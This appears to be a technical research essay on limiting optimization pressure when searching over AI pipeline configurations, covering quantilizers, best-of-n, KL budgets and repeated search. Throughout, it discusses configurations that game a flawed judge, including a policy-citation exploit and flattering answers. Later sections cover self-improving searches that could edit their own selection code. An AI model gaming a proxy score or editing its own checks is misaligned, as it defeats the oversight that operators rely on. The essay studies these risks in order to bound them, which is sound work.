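Quantilizers give the highest expected score under a cap, and softmax selection gives the highest under a KL budget. The next table adds softmax selection to the earlier comparison of quantilizers with best-of-n. It shows the selected configuration's expected percentile on the proxy score, which equals the win rate when there are no ties.

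| Rule | With a cap of 10 | With a divergence of 1.40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 0.950 (q = 0.1) | 0.877 (q ≈ 0.25) |
| Best-of-n | 0.909 (n = 10) | 0.909 (n = 10) |
| Softmax selection | 0.900 | 0.910 |

At equal divergence, softmax selection beats best-of-n by only a thousandth, and at an equal cap it does slightly worse. An engineer therefore loses very little by choosing best-of-n, even under a KL budget, for which softmax is optimal.

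Zhang and colleagues derived the best rule for each Rényi order α in between. It multiplies a configuration's base probability by

(score − t)^(1/(α − 1))

when the score is above a threshold t, and by zero otherwise. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so every configuration above the threshold gets the same multiplier and the rule becomes a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, it becomes softmax selection. The engineer's choice of divergence thus decides how much extra weight the very top scores receive.

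### Five kinds of configuration

All of these percentiles measure success on the proxy. How true quality changes depends on where the proxy is wrong, as a numerical example from Wahi shows. Wahi uses two faulty proxies to score five possible outputs, a to e, which can stand for five kinds of configuration. Proxy A overrates d and e, the two rarest kinds, and proxy B overrates a, the most common and least useful kind.

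| Kind | Base probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, expected true quality is 0.300 × 0.50 + 0.160 × 0.90 + 0.035 × 0.40 + 0.005 × 0.10, or 0.3085.

Under proxy A, best-of-8 returns kind c when all eight drafts are of kind c or worse but not all are of kind b or worse, which has probability 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or 0.554. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 samples from the top 0.125 of the probability mass, which consists of all of e (0.005), all of d (0.035) and 0.085 of c. Dividing each by 0.125 gives the selection probabilities.

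| Selected under proxy A | Best-of-8 | Quantilizer, q = 1/8 | Quantilizer, q = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.164 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.554 | 0.680 | 0 |
| d | 0.239 | 0.280 | 0.875 |
| e | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| Expected true quality | 0.680 | 0.728 | 0.3625 |

Both rules with a cap of 8 more than double the base quality, and the quantilizer does better because it never returns a or b. At q = 0.04, which gives a cap of 25, the overrated kinds fill the entire top fraction and the quantilizer loses most of its gain. Best-of-25 has the same cap but still reaches 0.543 because it often misses the rare kinds. Best-of-n does best at n = 8, and the quantilizer does best at q = 0.2, where it reaches 0.7925. Softmax selection peaks at 0.666 in Wahi's calculation. A well-tuned quantilizer therefore gives the highest quality here, but it loses more quality than best-of-n when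 the engineer makes selection too strong.

The cost guarantee works well under proxy A. Before selection, overrating averages 0.035 × 0.52 + 0.005 × 0.90, or 0.0227. A cap of 8 limits the average after selection to at most 0.18. The quantilizer's expected proxy score is 0.84, so an engineer who knew the average overrating before selection could guarantee an expected true quality of at least 0.66.

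Under proxy B, the same rules remove nearly all the true quality. Half of all drafts are of kind a, which now scores highest, so best-of-8 returns one with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, and expected true quality falls to 0.003. With a quantilizer, it is exactly zero for any q of 0.5 or less. Even best-of-two lowers it to 0.18. The average overrating among unselected drafts is 0.45, so the cap of eight times that average is 3.6, which is far above the maximum possible overrating and therefore guarantees nothing. Fixing the score would help more than any choice of selection strength under proxy B.

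Best-of-8 diverges from the base distribution by 1.11 nats under proxy A, where it helps, and by only 0.67 nats under proxy B, where it does the most damage. The size of the divergence therefore does not indicate whether selection will do harm.

Wahi makes the same point with a smaller example. Three configurations are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy scores the second one 1 and the others 0. One method can either leave the probabilities alone or shift them to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280 nats. Another can either leave them alone or shift them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013 nats. The first method's average overstatement is at most 1/3, its starting value, while the second's can reach 0.40 despite the smaller divergence, because it shifts probability towards the overrated configuration.

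Wahi also proves two modest results about divergence. If the proxy's error never exceeds some increasing function of the divergence, then a method's maximum divergence limits that error. And if one method can produce every distribution that another can, the proxy's worst possible overstatement is at least as large under the first method. Neither result is enough to rank two methods by divergence alone or to predict what a particular search will find.

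### How well the proposer covers good configurations

Limiting selection also limits how much the result can improve on the proposer's average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off for answers from language models. It measures how far a selection rule falls short of a target distribution that has high true quality.

The shortfall depends on the coverage coefficient C and the proxy's error ε. C is the average ratio of target probability to base probability, taken under the target. If 5% of drafts are good and the target draws only from those, in proportion to the base distribution, then C is 20. ε is the root mean square error of the proxy over the proposer's drafts. Huang and colleagues proved that for any selection rule, there are cases where the shortfall is at least ¼ · √C · ε. Suppose the proxy overstates 1% of drafts by half the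 scale and is otherwise exact, so that ε is 0.05. With C at 20, no rule can guarantee a shortfall below about 5.6 points on a 100-point scale, even with unlimited drafts.

The upper bound on the shortfall for best-of-n is the sum of a term that shrinks roughly like C/n and one that grows like √n · ε. The first shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain something good, and the second grows because a larger batch also includes rarer drafts, on which the proxy may be badly wrong. Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only like ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible rule achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If better tests cut the error to an eighth, the guaranteed shortfall falls to about a quarter for best-of-n and to an eighth for an optimal rule.

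Best-of-n is close to optimal when no configuration is much more likely under the target than under the base distribution. This condition always holds if each draft is either right or wrong and correct drafts are reasonably common. It can fail when quality has many grades and the best configurations are very rare.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives configuration c the probability

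s(c) = p(c) · max(0, r(c) − λ)/β

The engineer sets β, and the software finds the cutoff λ at which the probabilities add up to 1. This is Zhang and colleagues' rule at α = 2. In the ticket example, with β at 2 points, the cutoff is 76.85. The policy-citation exploit scores 95, which is 18.15 above the cutoff, so its probability is 0.01 × 18.15/2, or about 9%. The two configurations that score 86 share 69%, and the one that scores 88 gets the remaining 22%. In general, the cap is roughly the range of scores divided by β, and drawing more drafts does not loosen it. With a suitable β, the method achieves the optimal dependence on C and ε, while in some cases softmax selection cannot achieve it at any temperature.

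The method was tested on GSM8K with a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of unselected answers.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (smallest) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (largest) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the stronger ones. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β but did not tune n. They suggest the differences are small because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, and best-of-n is already near optimal in that case.

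Sriraman and Block dispute how far the criticism of best-of-n applies. They measure success by win rate instead of average quality, and the proxy's error by how often it misjudges which of two random drafts is better. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse than a quantilizer. Their proof also guarantees that a rule with a cap of k has a true win rate no lower than its proxy win rate minus k times the share of pairs the proxy misjudges. If the proxy misjudges 1% of pairs, a 0.1-quantilizer has a true win rate of at least 85% (95 − 10), and best-of-10 has one of at least 81%.

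A slightly worse configuration and a catastrophic one each count as one loss in the win rate. That may be acceptable for chat answers, but an operator choosing one pipeline for every customer will usually care how bad the losses are.

Coverage also matters when deciding which drafts to check by hand. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies a cheap judge recalibrated with a limited number of trusted labels. It bounds the resulting loss of quality using two factors, the judge's remaining error on the labelled sample and how well that sample covers the outputs that selection under the judge, or under the true reward, would favour. The remaining error is bounded if scores have a fixed range, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. An audit of typical prompts may therefore reveal little about the unusual ones that are selected.

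### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

InferenceTimePessimism restrains every high-scoring draft based only on its score, even if the draft deserves that score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this too conservative. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, they instead lower the scores of drafts that look unlike the usual ones. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for exploring unfamiliar situations.

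Caution uses the reward model's own internal representation of each answer. Yu and colleagues train a small predictor network to reproduce that representation on ordinary answers from the base model, without any labels of correctness. The predictor does well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

score − λ · (prediction error)

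and the answer with the highest adjusted score wins. The penalty weight λ is unrelated to the cutoff in the previous method.

The test of caution used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the answering model and OASST as the reward model. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks from other fields. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

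| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination nearly eliminated the decline at large n and beat the reward model's best result. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a bad score. The details of the predictor also matter, since accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% with a randomly initialized network as the prediction target, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test.

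In one of their examples, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format from the top of 1,000 candidates to near the bottom, and a short, correct answer in the right format rose to first place. Some of the gain may therefore come from favoring the expected format, which a simple check could enforce with less computation.

Yu and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model with linear rewards, caution beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows like √(ln n). The proof relies on strong assumptions, and caution still has the same cap of n as best-of-n.

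In a prompt search, caution could catch a strange prompt that breaks the judge, but it would miss an exploit that the proposer writes routinely. Under proxy B, half of all drafts are the overrated kind, which would probably look the most familiar, so the penalty would favour it further.

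## From selected configurations to deployed behaviour and repeated search

The bounds so far limit how likely each configuration is to be selected, but customers see only the pipeline's answers. After a single round of selection, the same bounds apply, on average, to the answers. They become much weaker over many rounds of search when each round starts from the previous round's winner.

### From configurations to answers

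Let B(y|x, c) be the probability that configuration c gives answer y to input x. If the engineer deployed an unselected draft, the probability of answer y, averaged over everything the proposer might write, would be

P(y|x) = Σ p(c) · B(y|x, c)

Selection replaces p with s and changes this average to

S(y|x) = Σ s(c) · B(y|x, c)

A cap carries over immediately. If s(c) is never more than k · p(c), then S(y|x) is never more than k · P(y|x).

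The argument for KL divergence starts with pairs, each made up of a configuration and the answer it gives. Selection multiplies the probability of a pair by s(c)/p(c), because B is the same before and after and cancels out. The divergence over pairs is therefore exactly KL(s‖p). Ignoring which configuration gave the answer merges all the pairs with the same answer, and merging can only lower the divergence. So

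KL(S‖P) ≤ KL(s‖p)

This is the data processing inequality again. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves it for Rényi divergences of every order from zero to infinity, including KL divergence and the logarithm of the cap.

Selection often shifts the distribution of answers much less than the distribution of configurations. In an earlier example, selection raised an exploit's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, with a divergence of 0.31 nats and a cap of 4. If the exploit misroutes 30% of tickets and the honest configuration misroutes 10%, the average share of misrouted tickets rises from 12% to 18%. The divergence between those two averages is only 0.015 nats, and misrouting becomes 1.5 times as likely, while the exploit becomes four times as likely.

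The inequality assumes that B does not change. If the provider updates the model after the search, the bound compares the selected pipeline with unselected drafts running on the updated model, which the engineer has never tested.

### Distance from the pipeline now in use

The comparison is always with the proposer's unselected drafts, not the pipeline customers use today. Suppose the current ticket classifier sends every message about a gas smell to an emergency line. The proposer leaves that rule out of 40% of its drafts, and those drafts score slightly higher. Best-of-two then selects a draft without the rule 64% of the time. The divergence from the base distribution is only 0.12 nats. But if the current pipeline never fails to forward such a message, the divergence of the new behaviour from the current behaviour is infinite.

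Adding the current configuration to the candidates does not solve this, because another candidate can still be selected. The engineer has to compare the selected configuration's answers with the current pipeline's answers on the same tickets before switching.

### One draw for every input

One configuration handles every input, so a 4% chance of selecting an exploit is a 4% chance that every ticket fails. The bound on average behaviour does not distinguish this from a pipeline that always gets 4% of tickets wrong.

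After the draw, the bound gives little information about the configuration selected. Its behaviour can differ from the average by as much as ln(1/p(c)) nats, which is very large for one exact 500-word prompt.

The option with the smaller divergence over the complete record of answers can be the riskier one. The data processing inequality applies to any outcome, including the record of 1,000 answers from one selected configuration. With best-of-10, that record diverges by at most 1.40 nats from the record an unselected draft would produce. If the pipeline instead ran best-of-10 separately on each ticket, the divergences would add up to as much as 1,400 nats, since van Erven and Harremoës show that divergences add for independent choices. Yet the single configuration carries the greater risk of total failure. Its divergence is small because deploying one unselected draft on every ticket already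 carries the same kind of risk. The 1.40-nat cap still limits the probability of total failure.

An operator can spread the risk by selecting several configurations from separate batches. If 20 configurations each handle 50 of the 1,000 tickets, and each has a 4% chance of being an exploit, the expected number of affected tickets is still 40. The chance that at least one configuration is an exploit rises to 56%, but the chance that more than a quarter of the tickets are affected falls from 4% to about 0.01%. A bad configuration is also easier to notice, because its answers differ from those of the other 19. Taking all 20 from one batch would help less, since that batch might be full of different wordings of the same trick.

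### Edit budgets and behavioural budgets

Some teams limit how much of a prompt a search may change in one step. Wahi distinguishes such limits on text from limits on behaviour, and the bounds above apply only to limits on behaviour. Changing "mark every gas smell as urgent" to "mark no gas smell as urgent" replaces one word but reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase of the whole prompt may change every sentence without changing the answers.

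Counting the possible edits does not give a useful bound either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), the logarithm of the number of possible 20-token insertions is already 230 nats. Wahi adds that a single edit may replace a large block of text, and that many small edits can add up to a large change. Limits on edits are still worth having because they make each change easier for a person to review.

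*STABLE* (2025) describes a behavioural gate for a language model that is repeatedly updated with small sets of additional weights. Before each update is merged, the gate measures the drop in exact-match accuracy, the increase in bits needed to encode the correct answers, or the KL divergence. If the update exceeds the limit, the gate scales it down or rejects it. An operator cannot scale down a sentence in a prompt, but can get a similar effect by sending only some of the tickets to the new version.

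A gate on each edit does not limit the total change. Suppose the gate allows a KL divergence of up to 0.05 nats from the previous version, and the classifier initially closes 1% of tickets wrongly. Five successive edits could raise that share to 5.5%, 14%, 26%, 40% and 56% without exceeding the limit. The five divergences add up to less than 0.25 nats, but the last version diverges from the first by 1.90 nats. Wahi warns against adding divergences like this because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the direct divergence can be larger than the sum of the steps.

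A stricter gate makes the sum even more misleading. With a budget of 0.0005 nats per edit, about 50 edits would cover the same distance, and their divergences would add up to only 0.025 nats. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) gives the reason. When probabilities shift by a small amount t, KL divergence grows like t², so splitting a change into many smaller steps shrinks the sum toward zero. The logarithm of the cap grows like t, so splitting the change does not shrink its total in this way.

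The simplest correction is to compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Wahi recommends recording the cumulative change to the text and testing for behavioural drift on a separate set of inputs. This test works best for common behaviour, because a small sample of tickets will probably miss a rare fault.

### Best-of-n inside the pipeline

Many pipelines also select at run time, for example by generating ten answers to each ticket and keeping the one a judge model prefers. The best-of-n bounds apply to this step, but only relative to the answers that the selected prompt produces. Wahi notes that these bounds do not limit the distance from the original prompt.

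Suppose the original prompt leads to a flattering but useless answer 0.1% of the time. The search selects a new prompt that does so 10% of the time, and the judge always prefers such answers. Best-of-10 then returns one 65% of the time. Best-of-10 has raised the probability by a factor of 6.5, which is within its cap of 10, but the search and best-of-10 together have raised it by a factor of about 650.

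The cap on configurations also covers the final answers if every draft runs with the same inner best-of-10 when the search scores it and after deployment. The reference is then an unselected draft that also uses inner best-of-10, which may already give many flattering answers.

The inner step can also change which prompt is best. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using majority voting, where the pipeline returns the most common of several answers. One prompt answers one question correctly 40% of the time and another 90% of the time, while a rival prompt answers both correctly 62% of the time. The first prompt is more accurate on average with a single answer (65% against 62%), but the rival is more accurate with a vote among ten answers (77% against 63%), because the vote will probably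 be wrong on the question the first prompt gets right only 40% of the time. The paper reports a similar reversal among three handwritten prompts on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

An engineer who tests prompts with one answer each and then deploys the winner with ten is deploying a configuration the search never scored. Mahmud and colleagues' method treats each combination of prompt and number of answers, n, as one candidate and drops the worse half after each round of tests. Models can also adapt to selection among answers. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a model trained for use with best-of-n learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones as n grows. Such a model might do worse if an operator later turned the selection off.

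### How caps multiply over rounds

Consider a search that keeps one current configuration, the incumbent. In each round, the proposer reads the incumbent and writes four new drafts, and the search keeps whichever of the five scores highest.

A cap needs a reference process without selection. The natural choice is a search that works the same way and gives the proposer the same kinds of information, but keeps one of the five configurations at random in each round. This search keeps the incumbent one time in five.

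A complete record of a 20-round search lists every draft, score and pick. Given the same history, the real search and the random search produce the next drafts and scores with the same probabilities. They differ only in the pick, which has a probability of 1/5 in the random search and at most 1 in the real one. Each round can therefore make a record at most five times as likely in the real search as in the random one, and 20 rounds can make it at most 5²⁰ times as likely. Summing over all the records that end in an exploit shows that the real search is at most 5²⁰ times as likely as the random one to end in an exploit.

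A single round of best-of-80 uses the same number of new drafts:

| Search | New drafts | Probability cap | Log of the cap (nats) | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds, four drafts plus the incumbent | 80 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| One round, best of 80 | 80 | 80 | 4.38 | 3.39 |

The cap in the best-of-80 row is relative to one draft from the original proposer, but the cap in the long-search row is relative to 20 rounds of random picks, which may already have drifted far from the original proposer's drafts.

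These figures are upper limits, and a real search may shift the odds far less. But the limit for the long search soon stops guaranteeing anything. If the random search would end in a particular exploit once in a billion runs, then after 13 rounds the limit no longer rules out the long search ending in it every time.

When caps on selection strength multiply across rounds, repeated search can reach their full product. *BOND* shows that M successive rounds of best-of-N are the same as one round of best-of-N^M, so twenty rounds of best-of-two select as strongly as one round of best-of-1,048,576. This requires each round to draw afresh from the whole distribution that the previous round produced, which *BOND* achieves by training a model to imitate that distribution. A prompt search usually passes on only one winner, so it fits this result less closely.

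Even a shift far below the cap can make a rare exploit almost certain. For example, an exploit might have ten parts, each of which raises the score a little. Every new draft keeps its parent's parts, and one draft in four adds another. After 20 rounds, a random search has assembled all ten parts in 0.26% of runs, while a search that keeps the top-scoring draft has done so in 97%, about 375 times as often. With best-of-80, no draft could have more than one part. The same calculation applies to a useful prompt with ten good instructions, which is why engineers run searches in rounds.

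Reusing a test set can raise the risk of a misleading score in a similar way. Suppose that, for any configuration fixed in advance, the probability of a badly misleading score on a random test set is at most β. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that after a series of choices based on that test set, the probability that the final configuration's score is badly misleading is at most β times the product of the number of options at each choice. With 20 choices among five options each, that factor is again 5²⁰.

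Larger test sets can offset this, because β shrinks exponentially with the number of items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, about 370 items are enough to give the winner of best-of-80 less than a 5% chance of being overrated by ten points or more. The 20-round search needs about 1,760 items for the same guarantee, provided the proposer learns nothing about the test items except which candidate won.

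### Limiting a repeated search

The simplest remedy is to run one wide round. Picking at random from the best eight of 80 drafts gives a cap of 10, whatever the scores are. The drawback is that no draft can build on another.

If a search runs in rounds but keeps drawing from the original proposer with the same request, the cap grows only in proportion to the number of drafts. In experiments, keeping the proposer fixed also limited improvement. In *BOND*, a summarization model trained to imitate best-of-N of a fixed starting model stopped improving on the reward, sooner when N was smaller. When the researchers replaced the starting model with the current one every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising. The coding-agent search in *Darwin Gödel Machine* gained little after its early rounds when the agent that wrote the modifications stayed fixed.

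Self-improving agents are the hardest case for a fixed base distribution. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that they reduce the separation between the designing agent and the agent it designs. The selected configuration becomes the next proposer, so samples from the original proposer reveal little about the configurations that later proposers will write.

Moving the base gradually is a compromise that slows its drift but sets no limit on it. *BOND* also tested a reference model that was a running average of past versions. For Gemma 7B, a small open model, this gave the same reward as replacing the reference every 50 steps, with much lower divergence from the original model.

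A total selection budget does set a limit. Caps multiply across rounds, so their logarithms add, and the engineer can divide a fixed total among the rounds. To use less of the budget in a round, the engineer can keep the top scorer with probability λ and otherwise pick one of the five at random, which gives that round a cap of 1 + 4λ. To keep the product of the caps at 10 over 20 rounds, λ must be about 0.03, so the search would follow the scores only 3% of the time. Over two rounds, λ can be 0.54. A small budget is therefore better used on a few rounds.

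*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* applies similar accounting to test data, using max-information. Like the logarithm of a cap, max-information measures the largest possible ratio and adds up over rounds. Mutual information, the corresponding average, protects much less against rare events. With one bit of max-information, a one-in-a-million event becomes at most twice as likely, but with one bit of mutual information it can happen about 2.5% of the time.

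Replacing hard selection with a quantilizer in every round does not solve the problem, because the caps multiply. A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of 10, so 20 rounds have a cap of 10²⁰. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An engineer could instead apply selection once, to whole runs, by running ten searches that pick at random, scoring only the ten final configurations and keeping the best. This has a cap of 10 relative to one such run, but in the ten-part example it would assemble the full set of instructions only about 2.6% of the time.

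### Configurations that contain an optimizer

A search over prompts and code can select a configuration that does its own optimizing. *Embedded Agency* argues that this is a risk in any search over a space rich enough to contain optimizers, because something that can itself search is often an effective solution. This has already happened in a mild form. The search described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* started with a coding agent that had only tools for running commands and editing files. Within 80 rounds, it produced agents that attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best solution.

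Soft selection among configurations does not soften the selection that a chosen configuration carries out when it runs. Suppose 5% of a proposer's drafts include control code that generates 100 answers and keeps the one a judge scores highest. Suppose also that the judge always gives its highest scores to a certain kind of bad answer. Drafts without this code return such an answer 0.1% of the time, and drafts with it do so 9.5% of the time. If the drafts with the code score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them half the time, and the average rate of bad answers becomes 4.8%. This is within the quantilizer's cap of ten times the proposer's average of 0.57%, but it is 48 times the rate for drafts without the code.

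MIRI's reply to the worry about delegating to a maximizer holds only if the proposer rarely proposes such delegation, which is doubtful here. Generating several answers and keeping the best is a standard technique, and a language model trained on text about agent design will often propose it. The reply is more convincing for rarer designs, such as a ticket classifier that launches its own search for better prompts.

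A further problem, raised in *Embedded Agency*, is that a quantilizer has no special reason to use quantilization in the agents it builds or in later versions of itself. Suppose a search can edit its own selection code, and one candidate edit replaces the random pick with the top scorer. That edit will probably find configurations with higher proxy scores, which would count in its favour. The outer cap limits how likely the search is to adopt the edit, but it does not limit selection in later rounds.

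The engineer can avoid much of this by keeping selection out of the editable configuration. The code that runs the pipeline can fix the number of answers per ticket, and the code that runs the search can be kept where no draft can change it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests research into a similar idea, in which a part of the system that the agent cannot modify can evaluate and halt the rest. If drafts can choose their own n, the engineer can at least multiply the outer cap by the largest n allowed. For a 0.1-quantilizer and an inner best-of-100, that gives a limit of 1,000 relative to drafts without inner selection, provided the inner step does not also change how individual answers are written.

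## Choosing the base distribution and the strength of selection

A probability cap multiplies the proposer's existing habits, so its value depends on what those habits are. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it warned that quantilization depends strongly on how the designer specifies the base distribution. For a pipeline search, a good base has four properties:

- An unselected draft does little harm on average.
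- Useful configurations turn up often enough for an affordable batch to contain some.
- Each draft is independent of the others.
- The distribution stays the same until the final choice.

The caps depend on a stable base distribution. Independence among the candidates matters most when the engineer checks the base in advance, because inspecting 300 near-copies reveals little more than inspecting one.

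### The ratio of harmful to useful drafts

Let b now stand for the fraction of unselected drafts that are harmful, and g for the fraction that are useful, meaning harmless and clearly better than the rest. With a perfect score, a quantilizer with q = g would always return a useful draft. With a flawed score, the harmful drafts may outrank all the useful ones. The quantilizer then returns a harmful draft with probability b/g, because harmful drafts make up b of the top g. The probability cannot be higher, because quantilizing multiplies the probability of any draft by at most 1/g.

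With b = 0.001, that worst case is 1% when g = 0.1 and 50% when g = 0.002, even though the proposer writes harmful drafts no more often. The table shows the worst case at several values of q.

| q | g = 0.1: harmful, useful | g = 0.002: harmful, useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.1%, 10% | 0.1%, 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1%, 99% | 1%, 2% |
| 0.02 | 5%, 95% | 5%, 10% |
| 0.002 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

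When g is 0.002, a larger q makes both harmful and useful picks less likely. No value of q gives more than two useful picks per harmful one, which is already the ratio among unselected drafts. To improve on that ratio, the engineer has to change the base or the score. Everitt and colleagues note that their bounds also depend heavily on assumptions such as how common good states are.

Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than the model it samples from also makes it more dangerous. The table is consistent with this, but the amount of danger added for a given gain in power varies. At g = 0.1, selection raises the chance of a useful pick from 10% to 99% and the chance of a harmful one from 0.1% to 1%, a trade-off many operators would accept.

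### Five possible bases

For pipelines, the nearest equivalent of the human actions in Taylor's example is an archive of configurations that engineers wrote for earlier projects. Past use is some evidence that a configuration does little harm, and a frozen archive is stable and easy to sample. Carey adds that the human examples must demonstrate any required behaviour that the score leaves out. For example, if the archived prompts never had access to customer records, the archive can't show how to handle those records.

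Archives are also small. In an archive of 60 prompts, a single harmful one has a base probability of 1/60, so a 0.1-quantilizer could select it up to one time in six. Engineers copy from each other, so the 60 prompts may contain only a few distinct ideas. The search also can't find a prompt that nobody has written. Training a model to imitate the archive would produce new drafts, but the model would add errors of its own. A model that imitates one engineer with settled habits very accurately might write nearly the same prompt every time.

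The engineer can also list the allowed parts and draw uniformly from their combinations. For example, five instructions, four sets of examples, three sets of tools and two kinds of review step give 120 configurations. The engineer knows every probability exactly and can inspect each part in advance. But parts that are harmless alone can be harmful together, such as a tool for editing customer records and an instruction to settle every complaint without asking. The probabilities also depend on how the engineer writes the list, since adding nine rewordings of one instruction makes that kind of instruction much more likely to be drawn.

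Useful combinations may also be very rare. If a configuration has six slots and only one choice in five works in each, only one configuration in 15,625 is useful. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) raises a similar objection to drawing uniformly from all possible plans. Finding a useful plan would take very strong selection, which is safe only with a tight bound on the score's error, and that bound would be hard to obtain.

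A language model with a fixed, neutral prompt can write configurations that nobody has listed. The engineer sends the same task description in separate calls and keeps the model version and sampling settings fixed. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline. In each iteration, a model writes a varied set of prompts from the task description alone. If it writes the whole set in one reply, the prompts are not independent.

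The wording of the request affects the risk. Jermyn compares asking for the plan of "a good person" with asking for the plan of "a good and extremely capable person". The second request should produce better plans, but it also makes a bad outcome more likely, because a more capable person can do more damage. In a prompt search, the equivalent would be asking for the highest-scoring prompt instead of a prompt that does the task. A reply to Jermyn's essay argues that the greater weakness is a training distribution that was never safe, so careful sampling does not settle whether a model can stand in for a trusted base.

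Small variations on a trusted configuration keep the drafts close to something with a good record. They also help with the gas-smell rule from the earlier example, because the engineer can lock that line and let the proposer change only the rest. *SAGE* (2026) describes a search that partly follows this pattern. In each round, a model reads the current best prompt and a summary of its errors, then writes several candidates independently, at a setting that makes its wording more varied. But the base changes whenever a new prompt becomes the best one. Starting every draft from the original configuration would keep the base stable, but the improvements would be smaller.

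An engineer can also mix two bases by choosing between them at random for each draft. The mixture's b and g are weighted averages, so its ratio b/g lies between the ratios of its parts. Suppose edits to a trusted prompt are harmful 0.01% of the time and useful 0.2% of the time, a ratio of 5%. A neutral request produces 1% harmful and 10% useful drafts, a ratio of 10%. An even mixture has a ratio of 9.9%, almost as bad as the neutral request. It takes about 20 drafts to produce a useful one, compared with 500 for the edits. Mixing therefore makes most sense when the engineer doesn't know which base is better.

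### Selection hidden in the proposer's prompt

Much of the selection can happen before any rule ranks the drafts, as Carey pointed out for language models in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021). Models such as GPT-3 can be treated as quantilizers because they generate human-like text. But their guarantees are very weak, because they quantilize at a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt.

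The reasoning follows from the definition of conditional probability. For any output c,

P(c | prompt) = P(c and prompt)/P(prompt) ≤ P(c)/P(prompt)

Prompting therefore has a cap of 1/P(prompt) relative to everything the model might write. If a human would write a given prompt one time in a billion, the cap is a billion, and applying a 0.1-quantilizer to the model's drafts raises it to ten billion, which is too large to guarantee anything. Treating the prompted model as the base and measuring selection from there is more useful, but the engineer can then no longer rely on ordinary human writing being safe and has to check the drafts directly.

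The same formula applies to filters. If a filter accepts a fraction a of drafts, it can make any kind of draft at most 1/a times as likely. If a filter rejects 80% of drafts as too bland and exploits always pass, an exploit rate of 1% becomes 5%. A 0.1-quantilizer could then select an exploit half the time. A filter can also make the base safer, for example by rejecting every draft that asks for permission to edit customer records.

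Removing duplicates, as in the earlier examples, makes rare prompts more likely to be drawn. Suppose a proposer writes a standard prompt 80% of the time and each of 20 others 1% of the time. Removing duplicates from a large batch leaves 21 distinct prompts, which raises each rare prompt's share from 1% to about 4.8% before selection begins.

The effect of feedback to the proposer is harder to bound. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes how several prompt searches differ in this respect. APE generates instructions from demonstrations, while OPRO (Optimization by Prompting) conditions each proposal on past instructions and their scores. If the model sees the policy-citation prompt and its score of 95, it may imitate that prompt in 40% of new drafts instead of 1%. That is a 40-fold increase before the formal selection, and no general rule limits it. Failure reports can have the same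 effect, because a judge's complaint that an explanation cites no policy practically reveals the trick to the proposer.

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested how much the proposer's evidence matters. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, did the tasks and rewrote the prompts over 20 rounds on each of five datasets. In the versions below, a rewritten prompt had to beat its parent on three examples before the search scored it on a full validation set, and the search returned the top scorer at the end. The table gives gains in test accuracy over the original prompt, in percentage points.

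| What the proposer saw | Average of five datasets | LiveBench-Math | Average of the other four |
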